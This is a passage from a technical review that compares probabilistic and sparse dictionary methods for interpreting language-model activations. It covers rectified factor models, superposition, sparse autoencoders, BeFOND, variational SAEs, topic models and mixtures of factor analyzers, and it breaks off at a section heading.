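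*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) faces the same problem when it applies NMF to tables of similarities between items. Simply holding out some entries to test the fit doesn't work, because the entries depend on each other. Researchers could use the evidence bound of a rectified factor model to compare numbers of factors without labels or held-out data, though the number with the best bound won't necessarily be the most interpretable.

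None of these experiments shows whether the prior would help. Semi-NMF's best results on language models came from sparse atoms, with no sparsity penalty on the codes. A sparse prior on the codes might remove weak, spurious activations, or it might merge several concepts into one atom, as happened with Hoyer's faces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits a probabilistic model to language model activations, but its mixtures of factor analyzers don't require nonnegative codes.

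The closest probabilistic counterpart to Shafran and colleagues' method is the gene model of Meng and colleagues, which combines sparse, signed atoms with rectified factors. A direct comparison on the same 200 sentences would take little compute. With 4,000 activation vectors, 14,336 neurons and 100 factors, one round of Harva and Kabán's algorithm takes a small multiple of 6 billion operations. The 20,000 rounds they used for their main artificial test would probably take less than a day on a single modern graphics processor.

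## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 atoms for layers with thousands of neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a complete dictionary needs more atoms than the layer has dimensions, so some atoms must overlap. This overlap makes the features harder to recover, even if the data follow a rectified factor model exactly.

### Opposed pairs and pentagons

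Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how superposition can arise in a small artificial network. The network compresses k features into d numbers, with d smaller than k, and then tries to reconstruct the features:

x = As

ŝ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b)

Each feature sⱼ is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts A and b to reduce the squared difference between s and ŝ, with more weight on features designated more important. The first line is close to a rectified factor model, but it has no noise, and the feature values have a different distribution.

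With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were zero:

- When they were never zero, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three.
- When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored the four most important features as two opposed pairs. In each pair, one atom is the exact negative of the other.
- When they were zero 90% of the time, it stored all five features as a pentagon.

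Opposed pairs were also common in larger networks. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they were the main arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. Suppose x = s₁ − s₂, where s₁ is the strength of a French feature and s₂ is the strength of a chess feature. French text makes x positive and chess makes it negative, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) recover the two strengths. This fails only when both features are active, because they then partly or fully cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the error in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* for independent features that are either 0 or 1. If each is active with probability p, the ReLU readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. The best readout without a ReLU explains 50%, however rare the features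 are.

Nonnegative loadings cannot represent opposed pairs, because wherever one atom has a positive entry, its opposite has a negative one. This rules out NMF and the original version of Harva and Kabán's model. Nonnegative codes can represent these pairs, and they also remove an ambiguity. With signed codes, x = 1 could mean either one unit of French or minus one unit of chess. A rectified factor model with signed loadings therefore suits opposed pairs well.

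The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, since they were never active at the same time and so couldn't cancel. Features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles, or side by side if there was no room for that. With even less room, the network stored only their combination. If a language model stored only the combination of French and legal language in a layer, no method could recover two separate atoms from that layer.

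It's unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to their toy model, and Shi and colleagues describe a similar model that has a different training objective and produces different arrangements.

### Two codes for the same vector

Consider five atoms of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. Atom 2 lies halfway between atoms 1 and 3, so

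a₁ + a₃ = 2 cos 72° · a₂ = 0.618a₂

The codes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.618, 0, 0, 0) therefore produce the same vector. Both are nonnegative and fit that vector perfectly. If atoms 1, 2 and 3 stand for French, chess and legal language, a French contract has the same vector as a text weakly about chess.

A sparsity penalty selects the chess code because its weights add up to 0.618 instead of 2. A sparse prior usually favors it too. If each feature is independently active on 1% of tokens, then, ignoring feature strengths, chess is 99 times as likely to be the only active feature as French and legal language are to be the only two.

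This is a sensible bet if the features are independent, because most such vectors would then come from chess, but not if French and legal language often occur together. If they always do, and are as common as chess, the two combinations are equally likely, which a model with independent factors can't represent. The toy networks tended to put features that occur together at right angles, which would avoid this confusion. If real networks do the same, the ambiguity should mostly affect unusual combinations.

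Unequal strengths don't remove the problem. If French has strength 1 and legal language 0.8, then

a₁ + 0.8a₃ = 0.2a₁ + 0.494a₂

Both codes now have two nonzero weights, but the wrong one still has the smaller total.

The toy network's own readout has the same weakness. Without an offset, it turns a₁ + a₃ into (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0), so the highest value belongs to a feature that is absent. If later layers read the vector in a similar way, the network will behave as if the text were about chess. The code that lists chess would then describe the network's behaviour correctly, even though the text is not about chess.

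### When a sparse nonnegative code is unique

A short argument shows which combinations a sparsity penalty can recover when there is no noise. Take a set of atoms T, and suppose some direction y satisfies

aⱼ · y = 1 for atoms in T, and aⱼ · y < 1 for all other atoms

For any nonnegative code that reproduces x,

x · y = Σⱼ sⱼ(aⱼ · y) ≤ Σⱼ sⱼ

The two sides are equal only if the code uses no atoms outside T. A code that uses only atoms in T therefore has the smallest possible total, and if those atoms are linearly independent, it is the only code with that total.

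In the pentagon, neighbouring atoms pass this test with a y that points halfway between them. Non-neighbours such as atoms 1 and 3 fail, because y would have to point along atom 2, which would then have a larger product with y than they do. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, so choosing the smallest total recovers only those five.

Without a preference for sparsity, no code in the pentagon is unique. The five atoms add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every weight leaves x unchanged.

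One more dimension helps considerably. Give every atom a third coordinate equal to 1. A text with a single active feature then has only one nonnegative code, and this remains true for any number of atoms around the circle. The French contract no longer looks like chess, but a second code still reproduces it:

(1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1.236, 0, 0.382, 0.382)

The weights add up to 2 in both codes, so a penalty on their sum doesn't distinguish between them. A prior with a point mass at zero, such as the rectified Gaussian, favours the first code, which is correct, because it has more zeros. This gives the rectified Gaussian an advantage in this case over the exponential prior implicit in the penalty.

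Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough idea of how many dimensions are enough. If at most L of k features are active, a search for the sparse code can succeed with a number of dimensions proportional to L log(k/L), while a single linear readout needs nearly L². *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million features with 100 active at once, where a search would need about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000.

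These figures ignore constant factors. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, recovery became reliable at about 2L log(k/L) dimensions. For k = 32,000 atoms with L = 100 active, that is about 1,150 dimensions, below the 4,096 of Llama 3.1 8B.

But the estimate depends on favourable atoms. The usual guarantee requires that, for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for every code s with at most 2L nonzero weights. This prevents two different sparse codes from producing the same vector. Random atoms usually satisfy it, but an opposed pair never does, because equal weights on its two atoms give As = 0. The arrangement that the toy networks learned most readily therefore breaks the standard guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that researchers already know the atoms, which is unrealistic, as Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) note in *From superposition to sparse codes*.

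### Finding more atoms than dimensions

Ordinary factor analysis can't recover the pentagon. With Gaussian factors, the distribution of the data depends on the atoms only through the matrix AAᵀ. For the pentagon, this matrix is 2.5 times the identity, and two perpendicular atoms of length 1.58 give the same matrix. The method therefore can't distinguish five factors from two, which is why it only makes sense with few factors.

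Rare nonnegative factors leave much more evidence in the data. If each of the five factors is active on 1% of tokens, about 98% of the vectors with any active factor have exactly one. A plot of noiseless data would therefore show five spokes, one per atom, so the number of factors is visible even though the data have rank 2.

The literature on overcomplete independent component analysis addresses this problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that it typically relies on factors being independent rather than sparse. A rectified factor model assumes independence and can also be sparse, so in principle it can have more factors than dimensions. The factors become harder to identify as more of them are active at once, because a sum of many independent variables looks increasingly Gaussian.

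The codes can remain ambiguous even when the atoms are known. The spokes would reveal all five atoms of the pentagon, but a contract with equal amounts of French and legal language would still lie exactly on the chess spoke.

### Why overlapping factors become dependent

Most vectors are less ambiguous than this, but overlap still causes explaining away, and the angle between the atoms determines its strength. For two active factors whose atoms have length 1 and inner product c, the posterior correlation is about −c, ignoring the cutoff at zero, if the noise is the same in every direction and small compared with the spread of the prior.

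For neighbouring atoms in the pentagon, c is 0.31, so the correlation is about −0.31. In an opposed pair, c is −1 and the correlation approaches +1, because the vector determines only the difference between the two strengths and both could be higher by the same amount.

The French contract shows a stronger kind of dependence. French and legal language are either both present or both absent, and chess is present only when neither is. Harva and Kabán's factorised algorithm can only converge to one of these explanations, and which one can depend on its starting point.

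Suppose the algorithm starts with French and legal language at 1. They account for the whole vector, so nothing is left for chess to explain when it is updated. If the algorithm starts with chess at 0.618, nothing is left for French and legal language to explain. As long as the noise is small, changing one factor at a time never leads from one explanation to the other. Gibbs sampling could switch in principle, but it might take extremely long.

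### What a one-layer encoder can't recover

A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this problem with starting points, because it computes the whole code in one pass. That causes a different problem. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a one-layer encoder can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions, even if a search could. For nonnegative codes, the argument goes like this:

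1. The encoder computes ReLU(Wx), and x = As, so the values before the ReLU are Bs, where B = WA. B is a k × k matrix, but its rank is at most d.
2. If only feature j is active, with strength 1, the output must be 1 for that feature and 0 for the rest. So Bⱼⱼ = 1, and the other entries in column j are zero or negative.
3. If features i and j are both active with strength 1, the output for feature i is ReLU(1 + Bᵢⱼ). This must equal 1, so Bᵢⱼ = 0.
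4. Applying step 3 to every pair makes B the identity matrix, which has rank k. But k is larger than d, so no such encoder exists.

The theorem applies only to exact recovery of every possible code. An encoder can still recover the code correctly almost always, as in the example of the opposed pair when both features are rare.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an iterative model called BeFOND and proves a related result for noisy data. If an atom partly overlaps another, the exact probability that its feature is present can't be a function of a single weighted sum of the activations. This limits ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, but not the repeated updates of a rectified factor model.

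O'Neill and colleagues tested how much this restriction matters using synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between its learned features and the matching true ones. When the methods had to learn both the atoms and the codes, sparse coding, which searches for each code separately, scored over 10% higher than the SAE. When the true atoms were given, an encoder with an extra layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and searching for each code separately scored highest. But the true feature strengths could be negative, which a ReLU can't output, so the gap might be smaller for nonnegative features.

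They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. GPT-4o described 500 features from each dictionary, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate each feature. The F1 score for these predictions combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Average number of active features | Features that never activate | Median F1 score |
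|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Two layers | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Separate search, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The two-layer encoder's features were much easier to predict from their descriptions. The separate search did no better than the SAE, although in theory it should. O'Neill and colleagues think their version of the search was poorly tuned. None of its weights were exactly zero, so they counted values below 0.00001 as inactive. Better inference may help, but how much seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

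### When the dictionary is the bottleneck

A poor code can come from a poor encoder or from poor atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two causes using artificial data whose true atoms they knew. The features had strengths between 0 and 1, usually with ten active at a time. They trained several kinds of SAE, then replaced each SAE's encoder with FISTA, a standard algorithm that searches for a sparse code by repeated small corrections, while keeping its dictionary. They compared the results with those from a dictionary learned by alternating between FISTA and updates to the atoms, and with those from FISTA using the true atoms.

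| Atoms | Method of finding the code | Typical correlation with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by alternating updates | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| True atoms | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

Replacing the encoder barely helped, while using better atoms helped a great deal. The SAE atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions.

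TopK was an exception in small problems. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with those atoms reached a correlation of about 0.87, even for feature combinations missing from the training data. Only about half of the features the TopK encoder selected were correct, so the encoder was probably the weaker part in this case.

Every method of learning the atoms failed on large problems. With 5,000 features, the cosine similarity was about 0.2–0.35 for both the SAEs and the alternating method. The TopK encoder activated about the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct. FISTA still recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true atoms, so the vectors contained the necessary information.

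The large tests used very little data, though. Each of the 5,000 training vectors had ten active features, so a typical feature out of 5,000 appeared only about ten times. Real SAEs train on millions or billions of tokens. In a smaller problem with 100 features, the alternating method's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 training vectors to 0.98 with 1,000. The SAEs hardly improved on that problem, even with 100,000 vectors, and the JumpReLU version got worse.

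A rectified factor model also alternates between codes and atoms, so it might share the alternating method's advantage in small problems. Its exact zeros wouldn't by themselves make the atoms easier to learn. Rare factors might even be harder to learn, because Harva and Kabán's algorithm updates these factors' means slowly.

On real activations, the alternating method's advantage was much smaller. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes to sort texts from eight datasets, for example by topic or review sentiment. For Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 atoms, average accuracy was 95.8% for the alternating method, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. For Pythia-70M, the corresponding figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. These classifiers can combine many atoms, so their accuracy is little evidence of whether any single atom has a clear meaning.

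## Probabilistic dictionaries tried on activations

Several research groups have fitted dictionaries with an explicit probability model to a network's activations. None has rectified Gaussian factors, but each shares some ingredients with a rectified factor model, so the results give some idea of which ingredients matter.

### Sampled codes and unstable features

A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a distribution over codes. During training, it draws a random code from this distribution and rebuilds the input from that draw. Baker and Li (2026), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, combined this idea with a TopK SAE. Their encoder gives every feature a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the sampled value is

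z = μ + σε

where ε is a standard Gaussian variable. The method keeps the 256 values of z with the largest magnitudes and sets the other 1,792 to zero. Training minimises the squared error plus a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the encoder's distribution to a standard Gaussian prior. The hope was that noise would limit how much information each feature carries, which would push the dictionary towards general features.

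On the residual stream of a one-layer language model, an ordinary TopK SAE explained 0.900 of the variance, while the sampled version explained 0.329 at best with the prior on. Turning the prior off by setting β to zero raised this only to 0.351, so the prior caused about 4% of the drop in explained variance and sampling caused the rest.

The sampled version adds noise before it selects features, which makes the selection unstable. In a trained TopK SAE without sampling, the 256th and 257th largest values typically differ by about 0.0001. The smallest σ that the sampled version allowed was about 0.05, so the noise reshuffles the ranking on every pass. In one trained model, two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 features, compared with 32 for two random selections. Nearly a quarter of the selected features had a mean of exactly zero, so noise alone had selected them.

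Baker and Li then varied the initial noise and tried JumpReLU. The overlap in the table is the number of features selected in both passes divided by the number selected in either. Random selection would give an overlap of 0.07.

| Initial σ | TopK, variance explained | TopK, overlap | JumpReLU, variance explained | JumpReLU, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 25% | 0.08 | 34% | 0.26 |
| 0.223 | 47% | 0.11 | 63% | 0.55 |
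| 0.082 | 72% | 0.26 | 77% | 0.72 |
| 0.050 | 75% | 0.29 | 78% | 0.71 |
| No sampling | 90% | 1 | 92% | 1 |

JumpReLU's selections were more stable, but noise changed how many features it used. With a target of 256 active features, it used 331 at σ = 0.223 and 122 at the highest noise level.

This model differs greatly from a rectified factor model. Its prior allows negative values and assigns no probability to exact zeros. All the zeros come from the selection step, which the KL term does not account for.

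A rectified factor model with Harva and Kabán's inference would avoid this particular failure. Their algorithm calculates averages with exact formulas and draws no samples, so the same vector and starting point always give the same code. Factors also don't compete for a fixed number of places. Uncertainty still has a price, because with a factorised posterior and known atoms the expected squared error is

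E‖x − As‖² = ‖x − A E[s]‖² + Σⱼ Var(sⱼ)‖aⱼ‖²

The last term is the average error that sampling would add. Its variances come from the model's noise level and shrink when the evidence is clear, whereas Baker and Li's σ had a fixed minimum.

Even a sampled version should be less fragile, because a draw from a rectified factor's posterior is zero with exactly the probability that the factor is absent. If all 2,048 factors were 99.9% likely to be absent, a draw would switch on about two of them by mistake. Baker and Li suggest a prior with mass at zero as a next step. They tested one layer of one small model, with an eighth of all features active at a time, which is much denser than usual.

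Rectifying the samples doesn't by itself make the codes sparse, though. *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* compares a Poisson model with a variational autoencoder that passes Gaussian samples through a ReLU. Giving more weight to the KL term made the Poisson codes sparser but left the rectified Gaussian codes about as dense as before. This makes sense if the Gaussian prior has a mean of zero, because the KL term then pulls each factor towards being active half the time.

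### BeFOND's on-or-off factors

BeFOND, the iterative model from Vafaii and colleagues, is much closer to a rectified factor model. It has the same equation, x = As + n, with atoms of either sign, independent factors and Gaussian noise that can differ between coordinates. But each factor is either 0 or 1, so it cannot vary in strength when active. The model learns the probability πⱼ that factor j is 1, so factors can be exactly zero as often as the data require.

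For each activation vector, BeFOND keeps a current probability pⱼ that factor j is present. It stores this as log odds, ℓⱼ = log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)), and starts from the prior probability πⱼ. One step of inference goes like this:

1. For each factor, subtract the average contribution of all the other factors from the activation vector.
2. Estimate how much of atom j the remainder contains. This gives the same two numbers as in Harva and Kabán's algorithm, the estimate uⱼ and its variance vⱼ.
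3. Update every factor's log odds at the same time:

ℓⱼ ← ℓⱼ + (uⱼ − ½)/(βvⱼ)

The evidence favours presence when uⱼ is closer to 1 than to 0. Less noise makes vⱼ smaller and the evidence stronger. β controls how far beliefs move in each step. The version shown here has the largest step size, and Vafaii and colleagues used it in their main synthetic tests.

Each step updates all the factors at once, so it suits graphics processors and takes about as much computation as a few passes through an SAE encoder. Harva and Kabán's updates lack this advantage because they change one factor at a time.

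The probabilities need some care, because each step takes the previous answer as its new prior and so counts the same evidence again. Suppose a factor has a prior probability of 1%, with u = 0.8, v = 0.1 and β = 1, and the other factors don't change. Each step then adds 3 to the log odds. The probability is 17% after the first step, which is correct given the other factors, but it rises to 80% after the second and 99% after the third.

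Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't ordinary Bayesian inference on one observation. In their synthetic tests, which used a β of 1.6 and 200 inference steps, solving each step's problem exactly would be like observing the same vector 125 times. BeFOND's final values are therefore better treated as decisions about which features are present than as measures of confidence.

Keeping the prior fixed gives a cleaner procedure, but its guarantee covers only a narrow case. If all atoms have the same length, and that length is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise, the best factorised posterior is unique and the continuous version of the procedure reaches it. Stronger features can produce several local optima, one for each competing explanation, much as in the pentagon example.

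### Learning rare atoms

The other main idea in BeFOND concerns how the atoms change during training. With ordinary gradient descent, a feature that is present on a share π of the tokens gets updates in proportion to π, so rare features learn slowly. BeFOND changes the dictionary in proportion to

(average of xpᵀ − AE) M⁻¹

where p is the vector of probabilities, E is the average of ssᵀ under the approximate posterior, and M is the same average under the prior. For an isolated feature, the term in brackets is π times the atom's error, M is also π, and the two cancel. Rare and common atoms then approach their targets at the same rate. The cancellation is exact only if E and M match.

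Firing probabilities in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark ranged from 0.05% to 40%. With this range, according to Vafaii and colleagues' theorem, plain gradient descent would take at least 800 times as long in its slowest direction as in its fastest. Common optimisers such as Adam reduce this gap but don't remove it.

Harva and Kabán's atoms don't have the same problem, because each update solves a regression. The slow parameters in their model are the prior means mⱼ. The corresponding parameter in BeFOND, πⱼ, moves towards the average inferred probability, so it responds directly to clear evidence.

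On the full benchmark, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, BeFOND recovered the true atoms better than every SAE tested. It was also best at detecting the rarest quarter of features. Another set of runs used dictionaries of 4,096 atoms for the 16,384 features and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,024 to 256. Over that range, the average alignment between learned and true atoms fell from 0.74 to 0.56 for JumpReLU and from about 0.71 to 0.49 for BatchTopK. BeFOND's alignment was the highest throughout and fell only modestly.

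Removing the interactions between factors eliminated most of this advantage. With 256 dimensions, alignment was 0.69 when overlapping atoms could suppress each other and 0.28 when they could not. This is good evidence that subtracting the other factors' contributions, as a rectified factor model also does, matters in practice.

But the benchmark suits BeFOND unusually well, because most of the benchmark's features vary little in strength when they are active, so they are nearly on-or-off. A feature whose strength varied from 1 to 7 would be harder to represent. BeFOND could use three atoms in the same direction, with lengths 1, 2 and 4, but then no single factor would represent the feature.

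### BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms. They used two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. Single-feature probing measures how accurately one feature can classify texts, averaged over 113 tasks. RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one attribute, such as the continent a city is in, without changing others, such as its language. The RAVEL score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others.

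The table shows results for the largest dictionaries. The Gemma Scope SAE is a public dictionary from Google. The third method also uses factorised variational inference but learns its atoms with Adam.

| Method | Training tokens | Single-feature accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 78.9% | 0.827 |
| Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE | 8 billion | 77.4% | 0.756 |
| Factorised inference with Adam | 50 million | 75.1% | 0.685 |

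BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion used to train the public Gemma Scope SAE. Much of this saving may not be due to BeFOND. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes, also reached 77.4% with 50 million tokens, and a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same number of tokens scored 0.748 on RAVEL, almost as high as Gemma Scope. Simple probing tasks evidently don't need billions of tokens. The newly trained methods were also trained on activations rescaled to remove correlations between coordinates, while Gemma Scope kept its original preprocessing.

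In the fairer comparison, with SAEs trained on the same 50 million tokens, BeFOND scored 1.5 percentage points higher in probing and 0.079 higher on RAVEL. The RAVEL gain is substantial and came from both parts of the score. BeFOND's probing accuracy rose by 1.8 points from the smallest dictionary to the largest, compared with about 0.6 for the SAEs. The methods differed less when the classifier could use five features. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

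Like a rectified factor model, factorised inference with Adam had a probability model and inferred each code by repeated updates, yet it did worse than ordinary SAEs. This is probably the most useful warning for a rectified factor model. Better inference doesn't seem to help much unless the atoms are also learned well, which agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that the dictionary is often the bottleneck.

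A rectified version of BeFOND looks feasible. It would keep the simultaneous updates and the correction for rare atoms, but replace the single probability with Harva and Kabán's two-piece posterior, which also includes a strength. The Gemma tests measure detection and intervention, not how well a short description fits a feature, and they don't show whether strengths would improve the features.

### A topic model with a point mass at zero

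A different probability model comes from the study of documents. A topic model represents each document as a mixture of themes, such as sport and politics. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, adapt this idea to embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text or image. Their model builds an embedding from a random number of contributions:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions θ.
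2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ.
3. For each contribution, choose a topic according to θ and draw a positive strength from a gamma distribution.
4. Multiply each strength by its topic's direction, add everything up, and add Gaussian noise.

This assumes that each topic has one fixed direction, as in the link to SAEs. The weight on topic k is then the sum of its strengths, and

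P(weight on topic k = 0) = exp(−ρθₖ)

which is the chance that the topic gets no contributions. Like a rectified Gaussian, the weight is nonnegative and can be exactly zero.

Unlike the rectified Gaussian, this prior allows a factor to be both rare and reliably strong. A rare topic usually gets one contribution or none, so its active values follow the gamma distribution, whose spread is adjustable. With ρθₖ = 0.0005 and a gamma distribution with shape 64 and rate 16, the topic is active 0.05% of the time, with mean strength 4 and standard deviation 0.5. The benchmark feature that a rectified Gaussian couldn't match has the same frequency, mean and standard deviation.

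The point mass disappears in the derivation of ordinary SAEs. To get the usual penalty on the sum of the weights, Girrbach and Akata let the number of contributions go to infinity while each becomes tiny, so the probability of zero, exp(−ρθₖ), goes to zero. For TopK SAEs, they replace the prior with a fixed number of active features, because the exact search over which topics are present is intractable. The derivation is therefore an interpretation of existing SAEs, and their experiments don't test the point-mass prior.

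Girrbach and Akata's experiments still suggest that nonnegative codes are useful for topic modeling. They trained SAEs on document embeddings, learned which words go with each feature, and merged the features into 50 to 500 topics. A language model rated the coherence of each topic's top words from 0 to 100. With 50 topics, the SAE topics averaged 77 across five text datasets, and the best other topic model averaged 70. With 500 topics, the averages were 71 and 60.

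The codes for individual documents were less convincing. The language model rated a document's active topics as relevant only 38% of the time, although the best competing method reached only 29%. A coherent word list evidently doesn't guarantee that a feature is active in the right documents. Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are better seen as themes than as controls for steering a model.

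### Regions instead of directions

*From Directions to Regions* fits a mixture of factor analyzers, which divides activation space into regions and fits an ordinary factor model in each:

x = cᵣ + Aᵣs + n

Here cᵣ is the centre of region r, and s contains ten Gaussian factors that describe variation around it. The fits used up to 32,000 regions and 100 million activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. Likelihood-based training is therefore practical at that scale, but only because the likelihood can be computed exactly when the factors are Gaussian. With rectified factors, the exact calculation would need a separate term for every combination of active factors.

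In other respects, this model is nearly the opposite of a rectified factor model. Its factors take both signs and are never exactly zero. The rotation problem returns within each region, so the paper interprets the ten directions together as a subspace rather than one by one. The model also treats regions as alternatives and does not add them together, so a French rental contract would need its own region or have to count as a variation within a broader one. The mixture model had the same weakness on Hinton and Ghahramani's images of bars.

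Even so, the regions often made sense. Some covered a broad theme, such as film genres, and others a single word in different contexts. In a test on 50 activation vectors per method, interpretable parts made up 96% of the mixture's decomposition by size, compared with 29% for public SAEs. This gap probably overstates the mixture's advantage, because the mixture has only two parts to judge, a centre and an offset. Annotators also judged the offset by whether nearby examples shared a concept, whereas each SAE feature's written description had to match the context.

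The mixture also did well in causal tests. On Gemma, using it to change a city's continent worked 86% of the time, compared with 72% for SAE features. Changing the city's country worked 60% of the time with the mixture and 56% with SAE features. Steering towards a region's centre had a median score about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one Llama layer.

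Later results are more mixed. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested methods on concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the model's activations towards those points, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2. To score high, the text must be relevant, fluent and responsive to the instruction, and must cover a variety of members, such as birds as well as dogs.

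| Method, on Gemma 3 1B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 1.58 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1.40 |
| Random points around the concept's average activation | 1.39 |
| SAE features | 0.99 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 |

Ordinary factor analysis had an advantage here because it learned from examples of the target concept, while the mixture and the SAEs learned from general text. In the third row, random points around a good centre did as well as the mixture, so the directions within the mixture's regions may have contributed little on this model. For days of the week, the mixture scored far below the SAE on Llama 3.1 8B (0.32 against 1.40) but was ahead on the other three models. Prompting was generally the best method on the larger models.

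Appapogu and colleagues found that most methods improved when they sampled around the concept's average activation instead of the origin. The SAE features had no such centre, and a rectified factor model would also lack one if researchers used only its atoms for steering. They could instead steer towards the average activation vector of tokens on which a factor is active.

### Dependence between factors

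Rectified factor models and BeFOND both assume independent factors. Girrbach and Akata need a similar assumption for their derivation and list it as a limitation. Independence is clearly false for language because, for example, words about dogs are also about animals.

A model with a false prior can still recover features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark includes correlated features and hierarchies, and BeFOND still recovered the benchmark's atoms better than the SAEs did. If the evidence is clear, the inferred factors can be strongly correlated even when they are independent under the prior.

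But dependence between features can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose an animal feature is active on 10% of tokens and a dog feature on 1%, always together with the animal feature. The correct dictionary uses both atoms to represent a dog. Another dictionary replaces the dog atom with the sum of the two, so a dog needs only one atom and the animal atom is used only for other animals. If both features have fixed strengths, the two dictionaries reproduce every vector equally well.

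An independent on-or-off prior prefers the second dictionary. The average cost of describing a factor that is active with probability π is

H(π) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π)

The dog factor adds the same amount to the negative log probability of the codes in both dictionaries. The animal factor is active on 10% of tokens in the first dictionary and 9% in the second, so it adds an average of 0.325 per token in the first and 0.303 in the second. Over a million tokens, the log probability of the second dictionary's codes is about 22,500 higher. More data widens this gap in favor of the second dictionary, which is the wrong one. If it were chosen, the animal factor would be inactive on dog tokens, a problem that SAE researchers call feature absorption.

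A rectified factor model has some protection against this because its factors have strengths. If the strengths of the animal and dog features vary separately, a single combined atom can't reproduce both, and the added error can outweigh the benefit of a simpler code. The model loses this protection if the two strengths rise and fall together.

### Dependence between tokens

Harva and Kabán's basic model also treats each data vector as independent of the others. This is reasonable for unrelated texts but not for consecutive tokens. If one token belongs to a rental contract, the next almost certainly does too. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that standard SAEs make the same assumption, because their objective sums a separate penalty for each token.

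They measured how far two language models depart from it by projecting a token's activation vector onto the span of the preceding tokens' vectors. With 500 preceding tokens, this explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of this is expected, since 500 vectors can span up to 500 dimensions, but the correlations also changed with position in the text, which a model with one fixed distribution for all tokens can't represent.

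The intrinsic dimension of the activations, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in locally, also rose steadily with position in the text. It stayed nearly constant in artificial sequences with the same statistics at every position. Later tokens may therefore need more active features than earlier ones. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE can activate fewer features than the local dimension requires, neighbouring vectors will have different sets of active features. A rectified factor model has no hard limit on the number of active factors, but its prior still sets the same expected number at every position.

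Ignoring earlier tokens discards a lot of evidence. Suppose legal language appears on 0.1% of tokens overall, but on 99% of those that follow a legal token. Knowing that the previous token was legal then raises the log odds from −6.9 to 4.6. For an on-or-off factor in BeFOND, a direct observation of strength 1 would need a standard error of about 0.21 to provide as much evidence. Evidence from earlier tokens matters most for faint features, because the activation vector alone leaves some doubt about whether they are present.

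Treating tokens as independent also makes the model's parameter estimates look more certain than they are. For estimating how common legal language is, a million tokens from a few hundred long documents are far less informative than a million tokens from separate documents. The evidence bound doesn't account for this, so using it to choose the number of factors may give too many. Image patches have the same problem, because neighbouring patches often show the same object.

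### Letting factors persist

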